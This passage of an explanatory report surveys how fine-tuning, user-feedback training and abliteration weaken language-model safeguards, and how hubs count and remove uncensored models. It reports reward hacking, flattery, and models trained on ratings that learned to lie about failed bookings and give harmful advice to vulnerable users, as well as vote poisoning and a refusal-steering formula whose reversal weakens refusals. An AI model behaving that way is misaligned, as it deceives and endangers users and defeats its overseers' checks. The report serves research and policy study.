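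Each model received a score from 0 to 100 on five sets of harmful requests and attacks. A higher score means the attacker succeeded less often. Another measure was how often each model answered harmless requests that sound alarming. The table shows the change from the original chat model in percentage points.

| Purpose of the fine-tune | Original | Safety score | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
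| Conversation, trained on content-safety data | Llama | −14.2 | −0.8 |
| Competitive programming | Qwen | −13.5 | −9.0 |
| Using software tools | Llama | −5.7 | −1.7 |
| Writing code | Llama | −3.1 | +12.6 |
| Following harmful instructions | Qwen | −2.7 | −18.6 |
| Assessing cyber threats | Llama | −2.0 | +10.3 |
| Removing refusals | Llama | −1.9 | −2.0 |
| Using software tools | Llama | −1.1 | −0.9 |
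| Filtering harmful text | Qwen | +0.5 | −23.0 |
| General instructions | Llama | +6.2 | −0.5 |
| Using software tools | Qwen | +18.5 | −29.7 |

The 11 models lost an average of 1.7 points, but individual results ranged from a loss of 14 to a gain of 18, so the average means little. The published average loss for the Llama group is 4.9 points, but that includes Meta's own raw model. Without it, the loss is about 3.1 points. No fine-tuning purpose had a consistent effect. The model trained on content-safety data lost the most, and the model that gained the most also refused far more harmless requests, so it may only have become less useful. Four larger Llama fine-tunes with 8 billion weights gained an average of 1.4 points, and four Qwen fine-tunes with 27 billion weights lost an average of 2.3.

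These scores may be unreliable. The two models that people had deliberately made unsafe lost only 1.9 and 2.7 points, less than several that nobody meant to make unsafe. The original Llama scored just 56 out of 100, so fine-tuning had fewer refusals to remove. The researchers also instructed every model to refuse unsafe requests, which its real users may not do. The three models that judged the answers all agreed on only 22 per cent of a large set of answers.

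*JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese conversations, offers a cleaner comparison between two publicly released medical models, both named II-Medical, and the Qwen3 models they were built from. The smaller II-Medical model scored 4.50 for safety, against 5.60 for its original, and the larger scored 4.85 against 6.40. Nobody set out to make these models less safe, but two models from one maker are too few to show how common such drops are.

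A fine-tuned model may score badly on safety because the original model was already unsafe, so comparing the two is essential. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026), some small models gave unsafe answers to more than half of the test requests as released, while Llama and Qwen2.5 chat models did so for 6 to 22 per cent.

Han and Takahashi also tried to repair the fine-tunes. They found a direction, v, that separates the original model's internal activity on harmful requests from its activity on harmless ones, and strengthened it in each weight matrix W of the fine-tune:

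W′ = W + λ v(vᵀW)

where λ sets the strength. Abliteration subtracts a term of the same form. One version of the patch raised the average safety score of the Llama group by 8.5 points, to slightly above the original model's, and needed no retraining. But it made three of the eight models worse overall, and anyone who reverses the sign can use it to weaken refusals. Other tools work before training, such as the one in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026), which scores each training example by the damage it is likely to do.

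### What a random sample would have to show

The evidence differs for each kind of damage.

| Damage | In experiments | In models people have shared |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker refusals | Yes, repeatedly, after harmless training | Yes, in some, while others refused more |
| More toxic answers | Yes, in five of six models in 2024 | A rise of more than two points in three of twelve, one of them deliberately uncensored |
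| Broad malice | Yes, after bad code or bad advice, but hardly ever after good answers to the same prompts | Not reported, and none of the three studies of shared models looked for it |

Researchers have uploaded broadly misaligned models to Hugging Face for others to study, and a survey would have to count these separately.

To find out how common accidental damage is, a research team would need a list of every text model on a hub that people have marked as a fine-tune or adapter, without the repackaged copies. For the small models, Han and Takahashi's list of 2,688 would be a good start. The team would draw models at random and test each one alongside its original for refusals, toxicity and answers to innocent questions. To estimate the damaged share to within 5 percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence, it would need

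n = 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05² ≈ 385

models. If none of the 385 turned out to be broadly malicious, the true share would probably be below about 0.8 per cent. The threshold for damage would have to be strict. A test that wrongly flags 5 per cent of undamaged models would flag about 19 of the 385 even if fine-tuning never did any harm.

Someone would also have to judge from each model's description, before seeing the results, whether its maker meant to weaken it. Otherwise it would be tempting to call every bad result deliberate. A second sample, in which models with more downloads are more likely to be selected, would show what people use. In the 2024 study, one model accounted for most of the downloads, so a count of damaged models could be very misleading about how many people are exposed.

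Neither sample would include models that firms fine-tune for themselves and never publish. For some of these, only the companies that run fine-tuning services could count failures. OpenAI already tests customers' models for harmful answers before releasing them, so it could report how often harmless-looking data led to a failure.

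## Whether users can train a shared chatbot through their feedback

Users of a shared chatbot get whatever version the developer is running, including anything it has learned from other people's ratings, whereas someone who downloads a badly fine-tuned model has at least chosen that model. One update can reach hundreds of millions of people within a day or two, so even a small change for the worse can matter a lot.

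### From a reaction to a new model

Developers rarely explain in detail how they use ratings in training, but Meta is an exception. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company trained versions of its Meta AI chatbot to earn more heart emojis.

The process starts with a log of user feedback. Users can press on an answer and choose a "Love" reaction, which they do for about one answer in a thousand. Han and colleagues preferred this signal to the thumbs-up because it was slightly better at predicting whether new users would still be using the chatbot in their second week.

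They then trained a reward model, a separate and smaller language model that reads up to ten turns of a conversation and estimates the probability, p, that the latest answer will get a Love reaction. Over a million logged examples, the training reduced

−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

where y is 1 if the user reacted and 0 if not. An answer that nobody reacted to therefore counts against similar answers. Because reactions are so rare, the team picked its examples so that one in ten had a reaction. This made each reaction count about 111 times as much, relative to silence, as it would in ordinary traffic, and so gave a lot of influence to the few people who react.

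Finally, the chatbot wrote several answers to each prompt, the reward model scored them, and training made the best-scoring answer more likely. Other reward models, based on the judgements of paid annotators, scored the answers for helpfulness and safety, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. A heart affects the chatbot only through the reward model trained on hearts. That model can score any number of answers that no user has rated, and it repeats any error it has learned each time.

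Meta tested three versions on real users, with at least a million prompts for each.

| Weight on Love | Love reactions | Helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The goodbyes are an example of reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without improving what the score is meant to measure. People often leave a heart as they end a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get one. The most heavily trained version repeatedly said goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish. Safety scores also fell, partly because people rarely give a heart to a refusal.

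### What Tay learned and what it repeated

Tay is the best-known example of users supposedly corrupting a chatbot. Microsoft released it on Twitter in March 2016 for Americans aged 18 to 24. Within a day it was posting racist abuse and praise of Hitler, and Microsoft took it offline. BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* explained that trolls had fed Tay hate speech until it produced such language on its own. Microsoft had encouraged this interpretation beforehand by promising that Tay would get smarter the more people chatted with it (quoted in Fortune, 2016).

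Much of the evidence that users trained Tay is explained more simply by a game called "repeat after me", in which Tay posted whatever a user dictated. Many of its worst posts came about this way, with Tay copying sentences on request rather than learning from them. In an exchange that BuzzFeed News reproduced, Tay declined to make an antisemitic remark, and the user got one only by starting the game.

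Some posts don't fit this explanation. Tay denied the Holocaust when a user asked whether it had happened. It may have picked that up from other users or from the text Microsoft had built it on. In *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), Microsoft blamed a "coordinated attack" that exploited a vulnerability, but did not identify the vulnerability or explain whether the attack had altered what Tay had learned. Tay is therefore weak evidence that users can retrain a public chatbot, though it is good evidence that they will attack one within hours.

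### The flattering update to GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had started flattering users, although nobody had attacked it. The model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI published two accounts within days. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the behaviour to too much focus on short-term feedback, and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains the mechanism in more detail.

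The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including fresher data, better use of memory (stored text about a user, which does not alter the weights) and a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so the ratings probably added to the flattery. They are still only one of several suspected causes, and OpenAI has not published an experiment that separates the effects of these changes.

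The update passed its checks before release. It generally did well on fixed sets of test questions, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. The safety tests mostly concerned malicious users. Staff had discussed the risk of flattery for some time, but none of the tests required for release measured it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, while others worried more about its tone and style. OpenAI released it anyway because the trial users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

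The trial with users was a poor safeguard against this fault because it measured, among other things, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A model trained to win approval should get good ratings whether it has become more useful or just more flattering.

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. By Sunday the problem was clear, and late that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The service had 500 million weekly users, and the update was gone about five days after it first appeared.

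### Harm aimed at a few users

Five months earlier, an experiment had produced much worse behaviour from the same incentive. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, started with a small Llama model that had its safety training intact. Other language models played the users and rated its answers. In each round the researchers trained the model towards the best-rated conversations and away from the worst-rated, then collected new conversations with the updated model. They tried four settings:

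- Users in a therapy-like chat wanted encouragement to drink, steal or become violent, and the model learned to give it.
- Users asked for a booking that failed without their seeing the error. The model learned to tell them it had succeeded, or to talk them out of the trip.
- Users were unsure whether to try something risky, such as gambling, and rated the conversation well if they enjoyed it. The model learned to leave out the dangers.
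- Users asked about politics, and the model learned to agree even with extreme views.

The researchers then made only 2 per cent of the therapy users reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to give those users harmful encouragement and still gave the others appropriate advice. The profiles it received described the vulnerable users as gullible or dependent, which made them easy to recognise, but the result held when the profiles left out these descriptions.

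Such narrow harm is easy to miss. If 2 per cent of users are vulnerable, a reviewer who reads 100 random conversations has a 13 per cent chance (0.98¹⁰⁰) of seeing none with a vulnerable user. The model trained with that share of vulnerable users scored no worse than the original on standard tests for flattery and toxicity. Adding ordinary safety examples, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data, improved some test scores but did little to reduce the harm. Williams and colleagues also used GPT-4o-mini to filter out harmful conversations before training, which helped in some settings. In the booking setting, however, the model stopped falsely telling users that their bookings had succeeded and began steering them away from booking, which the filter was worse at recognising.

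No real users took part, and the researchers designed the ratings that rewarded the harm. They admit that the setting with undecided users is unrealistic. The experiment doesn't measure how many real people would reward a chatbot for encouraging an addiction, but it shows that a developer could train on such ratings, see satisfaction rise and the model pass the usual tests, and not know that a few users were getting dangerous advice.

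### Planting a claim through votes

The users in these cases were not trying to change the model for anyone else. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether someone with only an ordinary account could do this deliberately. Their imagined attacker can write prompts and rate answers, but cannot write the answers or access the training data.

The team trained small open-weight models on mixtures of ordinary and malicious feedback. A few hundred malicious votes among thousands made the models much more likely to choose invented facts or false financial news in multiple-choice questions, while their general abilities hardly changed. When the models wrote their own answers, they mostly still got the facts right, although the training more easily led them to write insecure code. The effect was much weaker with a second common training method.

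Hillel and colleagues found that an attack's success depended mainly on the number of malicious votes rather than their share, because the honest votes concerned other subjects and did not contradict them. Millions of honest ratings may therefore not cancel the effect of a few hundred malicious ones. But a few hundred votes would make up a far smaller share of Meta's million examples than of any mixture in this experiment, so it's uncertain how far the finding extends. The researchers also could not test commercial safeguards. They showed a possible method of attack, which is weaker evidence than an observed attack on a public chatbot.

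### Models that learn from use continually

OpenAI could restore the old GPT-4o because it released updates one at a time and kept the previous version. Some researchers now want models to learn from use much more often. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) proposes a loop in which each improved model is deployed to gather experience for the next round. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) uses what people write after an answer, such as a complaint that the model ignored an instruction. The method compares the original answer with what the model would have answered had it seen the follow-up message. Models trained this way on real conversations followed instructions better and did not lose other abilities.

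Ordinary feedback can therefore improve a model. Repeated rounds of training add a further risk, because each version of the model collects the training data for the next. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, followed very small models through 127 trials, each lasting up to a simulated year. A model shopped online for a simulated user during the day, then trained at night on the attempts that a judge had accepted as successful.

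When the judge had access to the true outcome, the model's score rose from 13 to about 62 out of 100 within a week and stayed there. In another experiment, a separate model judged each attempt from the user's reaction. Three of five trials collapsed after the first night, and those models rarely bought anything afterwards. They had trained on one to three failed attempts because the judge counted polite thanks as approval. A stricter judge that did not count polite thanks kept four of five trials near the top for two weeks. By day 60 those four had fallen to between 9 and 22, apparently because they had too few good examples to learn from.

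In a customer-service test, the simulated customers could not see whether the model had completed their request. Four-fifths of the attempts the model learned from were failures that customers had thanked it for. These failures resemble the hidden booking errors in the experiment by Williams and colleagues. Reading the customers' words more carefully would not have revealed them, because the customers did not know the requests had failed.

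Kongsilp studied models that each served one simulated user. A shared chatbot would not collapse because one person was polite. But pooling helps only with mistakes that differ between people. If all raters share a bias b, and their individual errors have a typical size s, the error in the average of n ratings is roughly

b + s/√n

With millions of ratings, the second term almost disappears, but b stays the same. If most people rate answers that flatter them a little too highly, collecting more ratings only makes the developer more confident in the wrong result.

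### Detecting drift and manipulation early

The shared bias b causes collective drift, in which many honest ratings push a model in the same direction. Deliberate manipulation takes a smaller group and leaves different traces.

| | Collective drift | Deliberate manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Likely change | Tone and agreement across many subjects | A chosen claim or habit |
| Appearance of the ratings | Normal | Many similar prompts with votes in one direction |
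| Earliest useful check | A flattery test before release | A check of the votes before training |

In a simple flattery test, the developer asks a model the same factual question twice, once as a user who believes the right answer and once as a user who believes a wrong one. If the new version changes its answer to suit the user more often than the old version did, the developer is warned before anyone outside the company is affected. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to add flattery tests to its release process and to let behaviour problems block a release. Because standard tests missed the targeted harm, Williams and colleagues also recommend inspecting answers to the kinds of conversation used in training, which only the developer can do.

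Gradual release can reveal problems that prepared questions miss, if the developer measures something other than users' approval. At Meta, the share of answers containing a goodbye rose from 0.72 to 2.8 per cent. Comparing about 620 answers from each version would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise that large, but only if the developer thought to count goodbyes. When a chatbot handles a booking, the developer could check whether the reservation exists. OpenAI planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction and to test some updates on volunteers first.

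A developer could detect manipulation by looking for accounts that keep rating near-identical prompts, or for a sudden rise in praise for one unusual claim. It could also train a trial version of the model without the suspicious votes and see whether it still makes the claim. If only five votes from each account counted, an attacker who needed 500 would have to control 100 accounts. These checks would produce false alarms, for example when a teacher has a whole class ask the same question.

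Little is known about which checks companies use. Han and colleagues tried lightly filtering out ratings that penalised the chatbot for proper refusals, but this barely helped, so they kept even adversarial examples in the data and relied on the separate safety reward to counteract them. Neither of OpenAI's accounts describes a check for coordinated voting, though a company with such a check would have good reason to keep the details from attackers. Meta's safety reward, which was trained to recognise harmful answers, may also let through a false claim about the stock market, and the Love reward model was poor at telling true answers from false ones.

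## How far altered models have spread, and whether removing them works

Chan and colleagues expected the altered models shared on hubs to multiply faster than anyone could evaluate them. Researchers have since tried to count these models and found that they have multiplied, though much of the growth comes from repackaged copies of the same models. It is much less clear what a hub achieves by deleting altered models.

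### Counting uncensored models

10a Labs published the most detailed count in September 2026. Its researchers searched Hugging Face for models and datasets uploaded between January 2024 and early March 2026. They used 43 search terms that strongly suggest missing safeguards and 12 that do so only in context. Some of the terms were in Chinese or Japanese. The researchers also went through everything from 15 prolific uploaders. OpenAI's GPT-5 then sorted the 17,727 results.

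| GPT-5's classification | Repositories |
|---|---|
| Original uncensored models | 3,471 |
| Compressed redistributions | 8,164 |
| Merges with other models | 547 |
| Malicious datasets | 178 |
| False positives | 5,367 |

A repository is a page on the hub that usually holds the files for one model. An "original" here is a model whose uploader removed the safeguards.

Two-thirds of the 12,360 relevant repositories are repackaged copies. Repackaging involves no retraining, so these copies are weak evidence that more people are altering models. But the originals alone came from at least 1,055 accounts. Of these accounts, 61 per cent published a single model, while the 22 busiest produced 31 per cent of all originals. *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026) puts the hub's total at more than 3 million models, so uncensored models account for well under 1 per cent.

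10a Labs did not check GPT-5's decisions by hand or measure its error rate. Because nearly a third of the search results were irrelevant, even a modest error rate could change the totals by hundreds. The search also left out other hubs, such as China's ModelScope, and could find only models whose names or descriptions hint at what they are.

### The effect of Heretic

Before November 2025, abliterating a model required understanding its internals and working through several steps in Python. Weidmann's program Heretic reduced the process to one command. People published about 89 uncensored originals a month in the 22 months before its release, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after.

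Heretic's users produced only part of the increase. In November they made 132 originals, 55.5 per cent of that month's total. Other methods produced about 106, slightly more than the old monthly average, so at first people seem to have used Heretic alongside the older methods rather than in place of them. Heretic's share in early 2026 was 54 per cent. If that share held for the whole period, about 183 of the 338 came from Heretic and 155 from other methods, whose output had therefore grown too. Some of those 155 may also have been made with Heretic, since 21 per cent of all originals carry no sign of how their makers altered them. New base models may also have added to the increase by giving people more models to alter.

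This is good evidence for one step in Chan and colleagues' argument, that cheaper methods attract more people. The number of producers rose from roughly 640 to at least 1,055 after the release. About half of Heretic's users published a second model, compared with 25 to 31 per cent of those who used fine-tuning. However, the forecast was about people who use altered models for harm, and this increase is in people who make them.

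### What people build with uncensored models

10a Labs also searched GitHub, a website where programmers share code. From 44,705 candidates, it identified 1,643 applications that use an uncensored model, recommend one or have one as their default. General chatbots were the largest group, at 37 per cent. Cybersecurity tools and document-processing programs each made up 16 per cent.

10a Labs classified 411 of the applications, or 25 per cent, as explicitly malicious. This category covers programs for hacking, fraud or writing malware, but also the broadly described group that produce content "that specifically exploits the absence of safety guardrails". Only nine were dedicated malware generators. The remaining 1,232 applications were labelled ambiguous, meaning they could be used for good or ill. No application counted as harmless, because 10a Labs treats the choice of a model without safeguards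 as deliberate.

A program whose author advertises it as a hacking tool reaches the second of the four levels of evidence, because it is being promoted for harm. It may still have no users. The 1,643 applications had about 11,600 stars (GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks) in total, or seven each on average.

New applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. The growth began to accelerate in mid-2025, several months before Heretic appeared, so the surge in new models after Heretic cannot have started it. 10a Labs links the growth to Ollama, a program that lets people install models from its own registry on a home computer with one command. Ollama appears in the instructions of 43 per cent of the applications, and direct downloads from Hugging Face in 14 per cent. Developers seem to choose whatever is easiest to install, though the timing does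 not prove that Ollama caused the growth.

### Whether the altered models comply

The word "uncensored" in a model's name is only its uploader's claim. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, tested 20 altered models and five originals on 50 requests, such as for phishing scripts or election disinformation. The originals complied fully or partly with 19.2 per cent of the requests on average, and the altered models with 80.0 per cent. (10a Labs cites 74.1 per cent, a figure from an earlier draft of the same study.)

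GPT-5 judged the answers. Sokhansanj also judged 300 of them by hand, and the two agreed 99.7 per cent of the time on whether the model had complied. The choice of models is a weaker part of the study. It favoured the larger and newer models in each family, so the 80 per cent figure is not an estimate for every model on the hub with "uncensored" in its name. Many of the 20 altered models also had no direct counterpart among the five originals. One original complied with 39 per cent of the requests, while the other four averaged about 14 per cent.

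Altered models varied in how readily they complied with requests, but size made no systematic difference. A model with about 14 billion weights ranked sixth for compliance, ahead of several much larger ones. A model that won't refuse is therefore available to anyone with a good home computer, though these results do not show whether its help would work.

### Why published totals differ

Sokhansanj took the 20 altered models from a collection of 8,608 repositories. Other counts give quite different totals, only partly because they were made at different times.

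| Count | Date | What it includes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | Text models that match 18 keywords, originals and copies together | 8,608 |
| 10a Labs, originals | March 2026 | Models whose uploader removed the safeguards | 3,471 |
| 10a Labs, everything | March 2026 | Originals, copies, merges and datasets | 12,360 |
| NPR | May 2026 | Models listed as abliterated | over 6,000 |
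| Stokel-Walker | July 2026 | Models tagged as abliterated, uncensored or heretic | over 6,500 |

The counts in the last column were made in different ways, so the drop of nearly half between March and July isn't good evidence that uncensored models declined. Counts based on tags are lower because they miss models that reveal their purpose only in a description. Sokhansanj's keywords are broader and include "roleplay" and "unlock", which also match models that nobody has uncensored. Sokhansanj's collection also starts in 2023, a year before 10a Labs' does. Some repositories also disappear between counts.

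Counts of models with the same label are safer to compare. NPR reports that Hugging Face listed about 600 abliterated models in 2024, so this group grew roughly tenfold in two years or less. The total number of models on Hugging Face grew much more slowly, from over 2 million in September 2025 to over 3 million a year later.

Download counts are even harder to interpret. Sokhansanj recorded 43.1 million downloads for all 8,608 repositories combined, while a single ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had 38.4 million. Lambert and Brand (2026) explain in *The ATOM Report* that Hugging Face counts every request for a model's files, including those from automated programs. The count can therefore overstate use, as when a developer's test program fetches a model every night and adds 365 downloads a year, or understate it, as when a company downloads a model once and offers it to 10,000 customers.

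Hugging Face doesn't publish how many different people downloaded a model, so outsiders can't correct for this. Download counts may still show which of two similar models is more popular, but not how many people use uncensored models, let alone how many intend harm.

### Civitai's ban and the archive

The largest removal so far concerned image models. In May 2025 Civitai, a hub used mainly for pornographic content, banned models that reproduce real people's likenesses. According to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, payment processors, the firms that handle card payments, pressured Civitai because they did not want to be connected with non-consensual pornography. Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic of the University of Zurich found that Civitai then deleted at least 50,000 such models, most of which depicted female celebrities or lesser-known internet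 personalities.

Civitai had given uploaders short notice, but some users had begun to organise an archive on the chat service Discord when it first hinted at new rules. Hundreds of members downloaded the models and uploaded them to Hugging Face, some with software that transferred them in batches. They gave the copies names such as "Test model" so that nobody could recognise them from their pages. A separate website let people look up a deleted model by its old name, address or hash (a short code calculated from a file's contents) and linked to the copy.

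By July, 404 Media had used the researchers' list to find more than 5,000 of the models on Hugging Face, about one in ten of those that Civitai deleted. The figure is a minimum, because volunteers were still uploading models and there may have been copies elsewhere. The volunteers may also have saved the most popular models first, in which case these files could account for far more than a tenth of the use.

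Even so, the ban probably had some effect. People who had been able to search Civitai for a celebrity's name now had to know about the archive website. In Chan and colleagues' cost formula, the ban raised *C*, which matters most for people who would act on impulse but not go to much trouble. The ban did not affect files already on people's computers.

Advance notice of a ban is fair to uploaders, but in this case it gave archivists time to copy what they wanted. A hub could instead disable downloads first and hear appeals afterwards. Hubs could also share the hashes of deleted files and block exact copies at upload. Changing a file even slightly would get around this block, though many of the volunteers who moved models in batches might not have bothered. There is no sign that the payment firms put similar pressure on Hugging Face, which did not answer 404 Media's questions.

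### What Hugging Face forbids and what it removes

Hugging Face's content policy is hard to apply to uncensored models. It bans sexual content created without explicit consent, but 404 Media found nothing in it that explicitly forbids a model of a real person, and such a model might never produce a sexual image unless a user asks for one. The rule against malicious code is no easier to apply, since some unaltered models will also write such code on request.

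A newer rule may go further. eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, warned Hugging Face that Australians were using models from the hub to create sexual images of children. The company then changed its terms to require uploaders to take steps to minimise the risk that their models "could be used to generate child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material", according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms. If Hugging Face learns of a breach, it must enforce the terms or face Australian penalties of up to A$49.5 million. Read literally, the rule could cover most abliterated language models, because their makers deliberately removed what stopped them from writing terrorist propaganda. Hugging Face still hosts thousands of these models, so it evidently doesn't read the rule that way.

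Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* lists several options short of deleting a model: making it less visible, asking its owner to restrict access or make it private, and disabling it. Their use depends largely on somebody reporting the model first. According to Hugging Face's help page *Moderation*, a report opens a public discussion. This may deter a person who has found a sexual model of herself from reporting it.

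Hugging Face has enforced its rules unevenly. It blocked GPT-4chan within days in 2022. Yet Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found dozens of models for making pornography of female celebrities, which plainly breached the policy and were openly labelled with explicit file names.

Hugging Face has treated hacking models similarly. In October 2026 it deleted a version of GLM-5.3 labelled "abliterated for offensive cyber". A month later, Stokel-Walker found that the same uploader still offered another abliterated GLM-5.3 to users who accepted certain conditions, and that other people openly advertised models for attacks. The makers of one such model said that it was built for offensive cybersecurity and that in tests it had produced working ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until they pay. A rule about a model's purpose that covered the deleted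 model would seem to cover this one too. If Hugging Face acts only on the most explicit labels, uploaders can avoid deletion by changing the label.

Hugging Face has acted more consistently against files that can harm the person who downloads them. In November 2026 security researchers at Malspark found five repositories with malicious files, at least four of which had "uncensored" or "abliterated" in their names. Two contained a Windows trojan, and the other three tried to make AI agents download and run a script. Hugging Face had disabled all five by 29 November. But KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026), a German report, found a file with the same hash as one of the malicious files still available from Ollama, where it had 173 downloads. If even a malicious file can stay available on a second registry after the first has removed it, a model that merely doesn't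 refuse requests probably can too.

Nvidia agreed in September 2026 to buy Hugging Face for about $12.9 billion. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, promised that Hugging Face would remain open to models from every developer. Xinhua's *Nvidia to acquire Hugging Face for 12.93 bln USD* (2026) reports that Huang also thought Nvidia could help improve the platform's safety and model evaluation. Neither announcement mentions uncensored models. Nvidia could pay for more moderation and has more reputation to lose than a smaller owner, but its chips run many of the world's AI models, so it also benefits when more people run models on their own machines. There is no evidence yet of which will matter more.

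### A few redistributors or many authors

10a Labs describes redistribution as the most concentrated stage in the supply of uncensored models. Three accounts published 52 per cent of the 8,164 compressed copies: mradermacher published 2,905, Triangle104 published 936, and an account belonging to a student developer published 364. A moderator who targeted the models' creators instead would face over a thousand accounts, most with one model each.

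Deleting models one at a time works badly when there are several copies. Suppose moderators find each repository of a model with probability *r*, independently of the others. A model with *k* copies disappears from the hub only if they find the original and every copy:

P(gone) = r^(k+1)

If moderators find nine out of ten uploads, a model with an original and two copies disappears completely 73 per cent of the time. HuiHui AI's originals each have about nine copies on other accounts, and a model with that many disappears only 35 per cent of the time. Moderators can remove hundreds or thousands of these copies at once by closing a large redistributor's account.

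Closing the account leaves the originals online, though, and compressing a model again takes far less skill than altering it. Much of the work is already automatic. mradermacher's pipeline takes requests, and people have opened roughly 3,000 discussions on its request system. Someone else could run similar software under a new name. When TheBloke, once a leading source of compressed models, became much less active, Sokhansanj's count kept rising, and mradermacher now dominates. This is only a partial precedent because TheBloke withdrew voluntarily, and others might be less eager to take over from an account that the hub had banned.

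It is also uncertain how many people depend on the copies. Sokhansanj attributes only 10.1 per cent of tracked downloads to compressed models, but this is probably much too low, because Sokhansanj inferred compression from labels and treated unlabelled models as uncompressed. The figure would make redistributors fairly unimportant, yet mradermacher alone, which specialises in compressed copies, had 21.5 per cent of the downloads in the same study. Downloads were clearly concentrated in a few accounts, with 20 of the 1,303 serving 85.8 per cent of the total, though these 20 include authors as well as redistributors.

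Deleting whole accounts would also remove ordinary models. The student's account holds more than 26,000 models, and deleting it would remove about 70 others for every uncensored one. According to 10a Labs, 80 per cent of mradermacher's models are uncensored, which would make that account a better target. But 10a Labs gives the student's share as 6 per cent when its own counts imply about 1.4 per cent, so the 80 per cent figure needs checking before anyone acts on it. A hub could avoid removing ordinary models by requiring large redistributors to stop repackaging models on a blocked list, and closing the accounts of only those that refuse.

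10a Labs found that Dolphin, a family of uncensored models, powers 30 per cent of the applications, mainly because people can install it from Ollama by default. If Ollama stopped listing Dolphin, developers of new applications would have to find a replacement and set it up themselves. 10a Labs concludes that removing authors' models does little to reduce availability, and this is true if availability means that a copy survives somewhere. But the number of people who use a model may depend more on whether it is the default choice, so removing one author's models from one registry could still reduce their use.

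These measures will probably have limited effect, because Heretic is free and a moderately skilled person can use it to make a new uncensored model from any small open one in minutes. Removal could still make a difference to people who would use a ready-made model but would not make their own, though nobody knows how many such people there are.

### A trial of removal

A hub could test whether removal works by running an experiment. It would choose 800 general-purpose uncensored models, each with at least one copy from a large redistributor, and randomly divide them into four equal groups. The experiment should exclude models that generate sexual content depicting real people, because the hub should not leave any of those online for comparison.

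| Group | What the hub removes |
|---|---|
| A | Nothing |
| B | The original |
| C | The copies from the largest redistributors |
| D | Both |

After 90 days, researchers would check whether each model was still available anywhere in a form that runs on a home computer. With two hundred models per group, the trial would have about an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between 90 per cent availability in group A and 80 per cent in group C. Lower availability in C than in B would support 10a Labs' view of redistributors. If only D had lower availability than A, the hub would have to act against authors and redistributors together.

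Availability is easier to measure than use. Someone who can't find one uncensored version of Qwen will probably take another, so downloads of the removed models could fall sharply even if use didn't fall. To account for this, the researchers would have to assign whole families of models to each group and count all downloads within each family, including those of new uploads. There are far fewer families than models, so the trial would take longer and could detect only large effects. Civitai's users organised an archive in advance, which nobody would do in an unannounced trial, so such a trial may also make removal look more effective than it would be as a policy.

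Researchers could start with the disappearance of Triangle104's profile and models from Hugging Face, which happened some time after 10a Labs collected its data and removed 11 per cent of all the compressed copies. 10a Labs says copies of the models remain elsewhere, but gives no figures. It has the list of all 936 models, so it could check how many had another compressed copy at the time and how many have gained one since.

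## Harms so far: sexual images of real people and of children

Deleting an altered model matters most when its output harms a particular person, and sexual images of real people are the clearest example. There is more evidence for this harm than for any other in the forecast. Most of that evidence is still about the tools, because investigators who find an image can rarely tell which model made it.

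### Models that imitate real people

Civitai let uploaders tag their image models, and one of the tags was "Celebrity". In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) concluded that almost all models with this tag served to produce realistic pictures of an identifiable person. They counted 34,439 models with the tag, uploaded between November 2022 and December 2024. People had downloaded these 14.9 million times. Another search found 197 models on Hugging Face, for a total of nearly 35,000.

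Four-fifths of these models were labelled as LoRA adapters. The tag was also broader than its name suggests. More than a thousand models also had tags linking their subject to Instagram, and one subject had fewer than 10,000 followers there.

To find out whom such models depict, the researchers searched both hubs for models whose names included "Stable Diffusion" or "Flux", two popular families of open-weight image models. They dropped the versions that few people had downloaded and read the names and descriptions of the remaining 15,349. Of these, 2,083 imitated a real person, and 96 per cent of those people were women, judging by their names. Of the 100 most downloaded celebrity models, 97 depicted women and one depicted a man.

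The only evidence of how many photographs and how much time and computing power such a model requires comes from hobbyists' own accounts. Many uploaders reported using as few as 20 photographs, though some of the most popular models had used about 200. According to one video tutorial, an adapter could be finished in 15 minutes on a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, which fits in a good home computer. Hawkins and colleagues did not train or run any of the models, for ethical reasons, so they could not say how convincing a 15-minute adapter is.

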